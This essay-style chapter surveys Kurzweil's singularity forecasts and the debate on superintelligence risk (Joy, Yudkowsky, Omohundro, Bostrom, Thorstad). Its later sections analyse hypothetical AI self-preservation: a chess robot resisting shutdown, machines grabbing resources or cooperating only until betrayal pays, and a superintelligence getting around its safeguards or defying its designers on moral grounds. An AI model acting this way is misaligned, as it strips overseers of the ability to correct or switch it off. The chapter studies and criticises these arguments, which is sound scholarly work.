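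Kurzweil came gradually to the idea that people and machines would merge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he recalled that his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with the spectre of machines more intelligent than people, and that he had found it hard to imagine what would follow. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass a Turing test, meaning that people could not tell its typed conversation from a person's. According to *Kurzweil's law* (2001), the same book predicted that computers with sophisticated emotions would demand civil rights. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) dated the singularity to 2045, and its 2024 sequel kept both dates.

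Vinge used "singularity" for the arrival of minds greater than human. In 2001 Kurzweil used it for technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of history, though unlike Vinge he thought people could still say something sensible about life afterwards. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he narrowed it to the event in which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. A reader could therefore accept that minds greater than human will arrive by 2045 and still doubt that people will merge with AI by then.

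### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

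The chart covers five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that each kind follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as a new kind takes over. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

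The mathematical model behind the law has two equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. C₁ and C₂ are constants.

- V = C₁W. Computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- W = C₂∫V dt. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power.

The second equation means that dW/dt = C₂V. Replacing V with C₁W gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and the solution is exponential:

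W(t) = W₀e^(C₁C₂t).

W₀ is the knowledge at the start, which has to be above zero or nothing ever grows. Computing power follows the same curve.

Suppose, for example, that C₁ is 1, C₂ is 0.5, and knowledge starts at 100 units. If we calculate once a year, computing adds 50 units in the first year, 75 in the second, and about 113 in the third. Growth is then 50 per cent a year, so computing power doubles roughly every 20 months and reaches 58 times its starting level after ten years.

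This model does not explain why the doubling time itself got shorter during the century. Kurzweil therefore added N, the amount that people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, so the growth rate rises too. He calls the result a double exponential. (The simplified formula he printed for it works out as an exponential of t², which is slower than his assumptions imply, but the curve he fitted to the historical data is a true double exponential.)

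The table compares both versions with a less favourable one, in which improvements become harder to find and the yearly gain depends on the square root of existing knowledge. The numbers are invented, and all three versions begin with the same gain of 50.

| Year | Kurzweil's basic model | Spending grows 20% a year | Improvements get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
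| 5 | 759 | 1,567 | 464 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 276,012 | 1,122 |

We could not distinguish these futures from a year's data. Which one happens depends on whether a given amount of computing keeps producing the same amount of new knowledge, and Kurzweil's equations assume that it does. He defends a different assumption, which links knowledge to computing power. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, calls that assumption conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. That is a fair point, but this multiplication does not make the next invention easier to find. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion had the same gap.

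Kurzweil responds to the related objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as rabbits in Australia eventually run out of food. He accepts that there is a limit, but in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) he calculates that a computer weighing about a kilogram could in theory do about 10⁴² calculations a second, roughly ten million billion times as many as all human brains together. Physics therefore leaves plenty of room for growth, but this does not show that engineers will achieve it at a steady pace.

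### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a human brain to turn his curve into a forecast about minds. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In his model, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and enough to match ten billion brains around 2049.

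Kurzweil called the hardware of such a computer a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for intelligence and said that its organisation, the software of intelligence, mattered even more. If the estimate is right, the curve can therefore show when hardware on the scale of a brain will become cheap, but it does not measure understanding, judgement or a machine's goals.

He also thought that errors in the brain estimate would make little difference. If the brain were a thousand times as complex as he supposed, the date would slip by about 9 years. A million times would add about 17 years, and a billion times about 24. These delays are short because he assumed double exponential growth. If computing power instead doubles steadily every 16 months, the rate he gave in 2024, the same errors would delay the date by about 13, 27 and 40 years.

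Kurzweil's favourite plan for the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would scan a frozen brain in thin slices and, from about 2030, send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones. Engineers would then reproduce the methods they found. He also described a simpler route: train neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells) until computers can understand documents, then have them read all the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s. Developers later built language models in a way much like this second route, without scanning brains.

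The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier objected that hardware was improving exponentially while software stayed brittle and unwieldy. Kurzweil answered in 2005 with cases where software had also improved. For one common type of equation, better methods had cut the number of operations needed to solve it by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985. He admitted such gains were less predictable than those in hardware, and said his forecasts did not depend on them.

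### Why merger would leave no two sides

Kurzweil's main answer to fears of hostile machines is that people and machines will not stay separate long enough to become enemies.

Implants already help some people hear and relieve the tremors of Parkinson's disease in others. Kurzweil expected "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells, to go much further without surgery. They would sit beside neurons, detect their signals and trigger or block them. They could replace the signals from a person's eyes and skin with those of a virtual world, or add new connections to the brain, and they would leave on command. In his 2024 book, he expected the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to be connected to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. AI would then be an "extension of ourselves" and no longer a competitor.

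Uploading would take this merger further by recording every neuron and connection in a brain and recreating the pattern in a computer. The uploaded person could keep backups, think faster and use various physical or virtual bodies. Kurzweil thought a mind without a body would quickly get depressed.

He also believes that AI would count as human even outside a human brain. He sees it growing out of human civilisation through millions of small improvements, each of which somebody pays for because it is useful. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2005) quotes a passage from the 2005 book in which he says that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us".

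If people merge with machines as Kurzweil predicts, nobody would end up in Bowman's position, outside the machine and trying to switch it off. But he expects human-level AI by 2029 and the link to the neocortex only in the 2030s. He also wrote in 2001 that a machine that reaches human level will necessarily soar past it. On his timetable, then, machines cleverer than people would exist separately from them for at least a few years, and merger could not protect anyone during that time.

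Kurzweil expects the artificial parts of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the two are joined. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the biological part would supply about 0.1 per cent of a person's thinking. It might still control the rest, but only if somebody had designed the system that way, so the merger would move the risk of misalignment into people's own minds.

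Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who has written about controlling superintelligent machines, asked which of us the AI would be. He thought the rich and powerful would merge with machines first and that others would follow only if allowed. Without regulation, the gaps in intelligence between people could become wider than those between people and their pets. Hibbard added that people also build and control nuclear weapons, and nobody thinks this is a reason to leave those unregulated. His objection is strong because it doesn't depend on machines rebelling. Even if a merger ended the conflict between people and AI, it could start one between people with different amounts of AI.

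Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people who prefer to stay as they are would see superhuman intelligences as "transcendent servants" that met their needs using a trivial fraction of the machines' power. Banks imagined something similar for the Culture. Kurzweil also concedes that two sides would remain, with the weaker depending on the goodwill of the stronger.

Uploading raises a harder problem, which Kurzweil himself raised, of whether the copy is the same person. In one thought experiment, someone scans his brain while he sleeps, creates a new Ray in a computer, and tells the old one that his body is no longer needed. The old Ray would object that the copy cannot be him, because he is still there. In another, surgeons replace his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones. He feels like himself throughout, and his friends agree, yet the result is the same as copying him and destroying the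 original. But the particles in an ordinary body are also constantly replaced, and nobody considers that a death.

Kurzweil left the puzzle unsolved and argued that no objective test can settle whether something is conscious. The answer matters to his forecast of a peaceful merger, because uploading is a way of surviving only if uploads are the people they came from. Otherwise, machines would replace people, as in Moravec's succession, as individuals volunteered to upload.

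### What Kurzweil says about danger

Kurzweil is an optimist, but he has never called the future safe. In 2001 he wrote that progress would become so fast that it would "literally get out of our control" and end the illusion that people can switch the machines off. Turing had offered that option as a partial comfort.

Most of the dangers Kurzweil described came from very small machines. Nanobots would have to copy themselves to be numerous enough to be useful, and if the mechanism for stopping them failed, they could threaten every living thing, as cancer threatens a body. A government or a clever individual might put invisible nanobots into a water supply to spy on people's thoughts or control them. Software running in people's brains could catch viruses. These last dangers exist only because of the merger, which lets an attacker reach a person's mind through the network it depends on. The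 Core's cruciforms in the *Endymion* novels exploit their wearers in much this way.

Kurzweil had less to offer on AI itself. Hibbard was puzzled that the 2005 book's section on dangers covers genetic engineering and nanobots but leaves out AI. Kurzweil discusses AI briefly later in the book and admits that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area". He argues that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one.

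Hibbard replied that a greater intelligence won't get around its safeguards if designers can make it not want to. This is a real gap in Kurzweil's argument, which applies to confining a machine but not to shaping its motives. Vinge's case against confinement has the same limit. But designers would still have to get the motives right, and Kurzweil's pessimism about technical fixes is easier to defend there. Hibbard expected some people to build machines that ignored the rules, and proposed using well-behaved AIs to find and eliminate those machines.

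Kurzweil's own remedy was a social one, an "open free-market system", which he thought would do most to give AI human values. He distrusted secret government programmes. Markets reward products that please their buyers, but they are much worse at preventing harms that buyers don't notice or that fall on other people. Hibbard also accused him of inconsistency, because in October 2005 Kurzweil had co-written a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and so had favoured secrecy. The cases are not quite alike, since it is easier for scientists to withhold one genome than for thousands of firms to keep AI secret. But the article shows that Kurzweil would restrict knowledge if he thought it dangerous enough.

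The 2024 book has a chapter called "Peril". In its introduction, Kurzweil writes that life on earth will change profoundly for the better by 2045 if people meet the challenges, but that if they fail, "our very survival is in question". Around the turn of the century, he had put humanity's odds of coming through at "better than even", which still allows for a nearly 50 percent chance of failure, and joked that people always accused him of optimism.

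### The exchange with Bill Joy

That estimate reached a wide public through Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In the autumn of 1998, Joy was in a hotel bar at a technology conference with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel earlier that day. Kurzweil thought people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil then gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which had not yet been published.

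In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) describes how uneasy Kurzweil's book made him. The passage that troubled him most suggested that people would leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society was too complex for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Alternatively, a small elite might keep control and no longer need anybody else. Joy learned only on turning the page that the author of the passage was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, which is very close to the story of the Hegemony and the Core.

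Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured, and argued for giving up some kinds of research:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a single replicator can become many.
2. Building nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information. With the new technologies, knowledge alone may be enough for a small group to cause mass destruction.
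3. Defences will arrive too late or be as dangerous as the threat. A nanotechnological shield for the biosphere might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack its own body.
4. The only realistic alternative is relinquishment. People should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous, and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's argument depends most on the third step, which has the least support. He shows that one proposed shield could go badly wrong, but not that every defence would. Vaccines, for instance, protect against natural replicators and are usually far safer than the diseases. He supported the fourth step better, with a precedent. The United States had given up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and international treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed. He admitted that monitoring commercial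 laboratories would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and reduce people's privacy somewhat. He also wanted scientists to swear an ethical oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

Before Kurzweil replied to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) had already called Joy's proposal unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier thinking on the subject. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, was friendlier. He agreed that the technologies were feasible and noted that he often defended Joy on this point against sceptics. When a prizewinning scientist on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that this was right at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so a hundred years of progress would take about 25.

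Kurzweil objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of miniaturisation across all of industry, so there was no single project to stop. He also argued that a ban would deny treatments to people with cancer and drive the work underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which engineers would agree not to build machines that could reproduce in the natural environment. Under a design called the Broadcast Architecture, a replicator would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Regulators, police surveillance and specialised defences would deal with the remaining risks.

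Kurzweil took some comfort from the response to computer viruses. Defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing, despite fears that viruses would destroy the networks they infected. When critics pointed out that computer viruses don't kill people, he said this strengthened his case, because society would respond far more forcefully to a lethal replicator.

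Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses works for harms that people can repair. A company can restore its files after an attack and improve its defences before the next one. If defenders stopped 999 of every 1,000 dangerous releases, that would be an excellent record against computer viruses. But if a single release that got past them were enough to end human life, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Stronger defences or fewer people willing to try would improve those odds, but Kurzweil offered no reason to think that either would improve them enough.

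Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Joy wrote about limiting technologies that were too dangerous, and Kurzweil agreed that some things should not be built, so they differed mainly about how much to give up. By 2005 they had written the article on the influenza genome together. Joy also wrote a comment for the cover pages of *The Singularity Is Near*, saying that he and Kurzweil still differed on the balance of promise and peril.

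Kurzweil's reply left several of Joy's points unanswered. He listed robots that outgrow human intelligence among Joy's three perils and asked who could be sure that they would stay friendly, but the rest of his reply is about germs and nanobots. A central server might stop a mindless replicator, but he later admitted that it could not be relied on to stop something cleverer than the people guarding it. He did not discuss the treaty on biological weapons, although it would have helped his case, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. He did not address Joy's doubt that a person transferred to a machine would still be human until his essay of the following year.

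Joy never drew a clear line between the knowledge to give up and the knowledge to keep, and he did not explain how to bring in a country that refused. He treated intelligent robots mainly as another self-replicating technology, so he said little about what goals they might have. Neither man answered the passage that had first alarmed Joy, about people gradually handing their decisions to useful machines. Fine-grained bans on replicators would not prevent this, and merging with machines would make it harder still to take those decisions back.

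### The forecasts in late 2026

In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and a million-fold gain in human intelligence by 2045.

The first of these looks much better than it did in 1999. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they still misread images that people find easy. Kurzweil's own test is the version of the Turing test in his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which has rules he describes as much harder than those of other versions. He has pointed out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since anything that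 solved every mathematical problem instantly would obviously not be a person. AI may therefore exceed people in most fields before it passes this test.

In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin republished his sceptical review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. The comparison fits forecasters who keep moving their dates, but Kurzweil has kept his date for human-level AI, which was 30 years away when he chose it and is now three years away.

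His computing curve has held up less well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the performance buyers of AI chips get for their money has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a range of 36 to 66 per cent (Epoch AI, 2026). At 49 per cent, it doubles about every 21 months. Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months implies growth of 68 per cent a year, just above Epoch AI's range. The comparison is rough because he plots the best value on the market, while Epoch AI averages over what people actually bought.

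The difference from his 2001 forecast is much larger. The formula he fitted to the twentieth century has computing power doubling every ten or eleven months by 2026 and implies a gain of roughly 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In the 2024 book he reported a gain of 11,200-fold since 2005 and concluded that the world was on schedule. That growth is exponential and very fast, but the gain is about a twentieth of what the formula implied, and the doubling time has become longer since 2000 instead of shorter. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he predicted another billion-fold gain per dollar within 25 years. At one doubling every 16 months, the gain by 2034 would be about 440,000-fold.

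AI still arrived roughly on time because spending and algorithmic efficiency grew faster than chips improved. The computing used to train leading language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Computing per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold a year, so the remaining factor of more than three must come largely from higher spending, which is N in Kurzweil's model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a test of AI was falling five- to tenfold a year. After dividing out cheaper hardware, it attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Kurzweil had told Lanier that he didn't need such progress, but algorithms have improved faster than the hardware he was counting on.

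Forecasts that depend on engineering inside the body, or very close to it, have the weakest record.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Glasses and contact lenses write fully immersive images onto the retina by 2010 | Missed |
| Computers read and understand documents by the 2010s | Right in kind, a few years early |
| Complete maps of every connection in a human brain in the 2020s | Far off |
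| AI passes a strict Turing test by 2029 | Undecided, and plausible |
| Nanobots in the brain's capillaries by about 2030 | No sign of them |
| People merge with AI by 2045 | Too early to judge |

In 2026 Kurzweil also predicted that by 2032 medicine will add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes (Gefen, 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*). The scientists in the article were intrigued but far from convinced.

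### Right dates and good outcomes

If an AI wins Kurzweil his bet in 2029, he will deserve credit for one of the best long-range forecasts anyone has made about technology, but the win won't be evidence about whether AI will treat people well. Joy accepted much the same timetable. He expected computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 by 2030, enough to build what Kurzweil described, and he feared that the result might be human extinction. AI arriving on schedule is about as likely on Joy's view as on Kurzweil's, so its arrival should not change anyone's estimate of the odds of a good outcome.

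Kurzweil has no comparable record on outcomes, because it is too early to tell whether the outcome he promises will happen. As he often points out, medicine, literacy and income have improved over the past two centuries, but humans were the most intelligent beings on Earth during that time. His expectation that AI will share human values therefore needs other support, such as evidence that good values tend to come with intelligence.

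Kurzweil's uneven record on dates weakens his case. He relies on merger to keep people and AI from becoming opposing sides, but the brain interfaces and nanobots it requires are behind schedule, while AI is nearly on schedule. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and a working link to the neocortex slips from the 2030s to the 2060s, people will live alongside machines smarter than themselves for more than thirty years before they can merge with them.

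## Whether greater intelligence brings good will, hostility or neither

Kurzweil expects AI to share human values because people make it gradually and for their own purposes. The other writers made different assumptions about where a machine's values come from. Kubrick thought that emotions come with intelligence. Simmons gave the Core interests that clash with people's. In Banks's novels the most intelligent minds are mostly kind, though he attributed this partly to how the Culture designs them. Clarke went further and expected more intelligent beings to be more cooperative.

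From about 2001, a few writers on AI risk argued that intelligence by itself brings neither good will nor hostility, because a mind can be extremely good at reaching its goals whatever those goals are. On this view, a machine could be very dangerous without being hostile to anyone.

### Anthropomorphism and the punch on the nose

People tend to treat a talking machine as a person. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called this "the curse of futurists" and attributed it to evolution. Human instincts for dealing with other minds developed when the only intelligent minds around were human. These instincts work well on people, but people also apply them to machines.

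His main example is a punch on the nose. A person who receives one feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist before having time to think. A young AI without those instincts might simply notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it might work out that the attacker wanted to damage it, and ask him to stop wanting that. To hit back for a good reason, it would have to discover a good deal more:

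- The attacker was targeting the AI as a whole, and not only its nose or its memory chips.
- People are less likely to hit someone who hits back.
- The benefit outweighs the trouble that follows when a machine hits a human in front of a crowd.

Even then, the AI would retaliate only as a means to some other goal, and would stop whenever retaliation was no longer useful. Yudkowsky considered whether the AI might turn retaliation into an instinct to save time. He thought not, because the instinct would save about a millisecond and would make the AI retaliate even when this damaged its other goals.

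Yudkowsky said much the same about selfishness. Natural selection worked mainly on individuals, so people's goals centre on themselves, but an AI's goals need not. It might look after its hardware only because the hardware is useful, as people look after their computers. Resentment evolved in tribes where politics helped to decide who got food and mates, so he called stories in which AIs rebel out of hidden resentment "outright silly".

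Yudkowsky still thought AI could be dangerous. An AI traffic controller whose only goal was to reduce congestion might start running over pedestrians, simply because it did not recognize this as bad. He thought films had trained people to worry about "exactly the wrong things", and listed clichés such as the evil AI that makes speeches to justify itself. Kurzweil's own website had published a short version of the argument, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), about six weeks before the long version.

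How well Yudkowsky's argument holds today depends on how developers build the AI. He reasoned that instincts are complicated products of evolution and don't appear in source code by themselves. But developers now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, in which people often hit back, boast and take revenge. A model could pick up these patterns without evolving them or being programmed with them. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might remember from human literature that people punch back, but might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it.

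People may also put human motives into machines on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions that people who would be happy to see machines replace humanity might give an AI the goal of preserving itself, as might well-meaning users who want something more human-like to talk to. A frightened machine like Kubrick's is therefore possible, but its fear would have to come from its training or its designers. Kubrick thought it would come from intelligence.

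### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky later turned from what stories get wrong to why they persuade. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he first used that phrase in a 2003 talk, then in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. To show how a story would read if the novelist didn't choose, he wrote a parody in which the hero, entering an alien spacecraft, carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

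Yudkowsky noticed that people cite films as though the events had happened, although hardly anyone believes that films show the real future. People would ask, for example, whether a clever AI didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, a film about a robot child, as if those were the only choices.

The basic rule of probability here is that the chance of two things both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens:

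P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Since no probability is greater than 1, adding B can never make the story more likely. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Detail added to the story | Chance of this detail, given those above | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent machine does people serious harm | 20% | 20% |
| It attacks openly | 50% | 10% |
| It acts out of hatred | 10% | 1% |
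| People fight it in a long war | 20% | 0.2% |

The last version is a hundred times less likely than the first, though it is the easiest to picture and would make the best film. Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic too. Proving that the war in the bottom row could never happen would remove only 0.2 of the 20 percentage points, leaving 99 per cent of the danger. Similarly, a pleasant story such as the Culture, with its orbiting worlds and drug glands, is far less likely than the general claim that superintelligent machines will be kind.

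Yudkowsky is right that fiction is not evidence of what is likely, but he is too severe about its other uses. A story can show that an idea is coherent, or draw attention to a mechanism that someone can then examine, as "The Monkey's Paw" did for Wiener. Writers on AI risk also invent cases, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. As a detailed forecast, the paperclip story is as improbable as *The Terminator*, and it is useful only if a general argument supports it.

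### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave such an argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he claims that even a robot built to play chess could be harmful:

1. An intelligent system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however people built the system.
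2. Improving its own software would help it from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself. It will treat any barrier to this as a problem to solve.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever. The system therefore has a reason to make its preferences consistent, so that it acts to maximise a single measure of value.
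4. If its goals changed, its future self would work against its present goals, so it protects them.
5. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it tries to stay on.
6. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it tries to get more of them. Nothing in a love of chess makes it care whom this hurts.

Omohundro later reduced the fifth step to a single sentence. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

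Like HAL, the robot needs no survival instinct, but the argument makes some assumptions. The robot has to take its own off switch into account when it plans. The checkers program that impressed Wiener considered only moves on the board, so it could not have acted to stop anyone from unplugging it. The goal also has to extend past the moment of shutdown, since a robot that cares only about winning today's game has no reason to keep running tomorrow. Most importantly, chess must outweigh anything else the robot values. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) allows for exceptions by defining the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

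His language sometimes undercut his argument. He told the Memphis audience that the robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess, which suggests a villain, although his argument was meant not to need one.

### Bostrom on means and ends

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed a more general theory in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, even though doing so helps with most of the things people want.

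Bostrom distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whether the aim is to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach. A superintelligence's only final goal might therefore be to calculate the decimals of pi. He thought such a machine would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

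The orthogonality thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) adds a more interesting qualification by separating a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly every combination of intelligence and goals can exist in any environment, from a weak one, in which nearly every combination can exist in some environment. Its counterexamples defeat only the strong version. Bostrom described one way an AI's environment could affect its goals. If others could read those goals and refused to deal with the AI unless it was trustworthy, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal.

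The thesis is a claim about which goals are possible, so it doesn't settle which are likely. Bostrom thought people could predict a machine's goals if they knew what its competent designers wanted, or if they had copied the machine from a human brain. The second case gives Kurzweil some support, since an uploaded person might keep their values, but Bostrom warned that the copying or later enhancements could easily corrupt them. Kurzweil's wider claim, that any AI growing out of human civilisation will reflect human values, has less support, because Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner even though human purposes had shaped it at every stage.

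Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" develops Omohundro's argument. Some things, such as survival, stable goals, better technology and more resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an AI with a modest goal may do so. If told to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could go on gathering resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking didn't set back any of its goals.

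He also explained why cooperation is weak evidence of good will. A machine whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi may serve people faithfully while doing so helps it calculate more of them. If destroying humanity would help it more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The cooperation Clarke expected may therefore last only as long as machines need people.

### Whether a rational machine would see moral reasons

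Some philosophers hold that a highly rational agent would recognise reasons not to hurt people, whatever it wanted. If they are right, a superintelligence should see those reasons more clearly than anyone. *Against Coercion* (2026) defends a version of this view, arguing that if there are objective moral laws, any rational agent, biological or digital, might recognise them as binding. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow them even against its designers' orders.

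In an older reply to Bostrom, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching given goals, from general intelligence, which includes thinking about the goals themselves. They argue that the usual case for danger needs both kinds, because the machine must be generally intelligent to outwit humanity, yet so narrow that it never evaluates a goal such as making paperclips.

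*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) answers that objective morality would not be enough to make such a machine safe. Three claims would have to be true together:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that discovers them must act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave each an even chance and treated them as independent would put the probability that all three hold at 0.5³, or one in eight. The third looks the least secure, since people often know what they ought to do and do something else. The paper still takes the possibility seriously. In it, the author admits having once dismissed an AI's moral change of heart too quickly, by replying that the AI's goal was, by assumption, to make paperclips.

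Bostrom's own defence of the orthogonality thesis is compatible with objective morality. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be brilliant at prediction and planning, and that a machine could be too, even if it lacked moral insight. His defence also doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, though *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to Hume's separation of reason from morality. A moral belief might give a machine some motivation to act, but the machine might have a stronger desire for something else.

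This is a good answer about danger, because a machine's power to do harm does not depend on whether philosophers would call it rational. It doesn't fully answer Müller and Cannon, who could say that a mind able to master every other subject would probably master ethics too. But to reject its goal, the machine would have to judge that goal by some other standard it cared about, and a machine that valued only decimals of pi would have no other standard.

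Even if the moral philosophers are right, a machine that follows the true morality whatever its makers want might not side with humanity. If it were morally better to replace people with wiser and happier machines, as Moravec's followers might argue, a perfectly moral superintelligence could agree with them.

### From useful power to seizing it

A different group of critics accepts that power is useful and denies that machines will therefore take it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that others tend to run together:

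1. Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The case for catastrophe requires that a machine would do great harm to get what is useful to it, but most of the arguments show only that some things, such as money or survival, are useful for many goals. The philosopher David Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same point to survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. Suppose a robot assigns a value of 100 to the chess it could play if it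 stayed on, and a value of −150 to resisting its owner. Staying on would let it play more chess, but the robot would still let its owner switch it off, because it dislikes resisting more than it values the chess.

Omohundro could accept this example, since the dislike of resisting is the kind of counterweight he wanted designers to add. The disagreement is about how hard it is to add one that keeps working. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a danger the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described. The answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows an understanding of the problem that the machines of older fables lacked. The answer is weaker evidence of how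 a model would act if it had real power and a strong reason to misuse it. Experiments on language models can test that more directly.

Thorstad also examined a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any one of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and it heads for the state it values most. If someone shuffled its values at random, the agent would value shutdown most in one shuffle out of ten and avoid it in the rest. Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind and conjectured that agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

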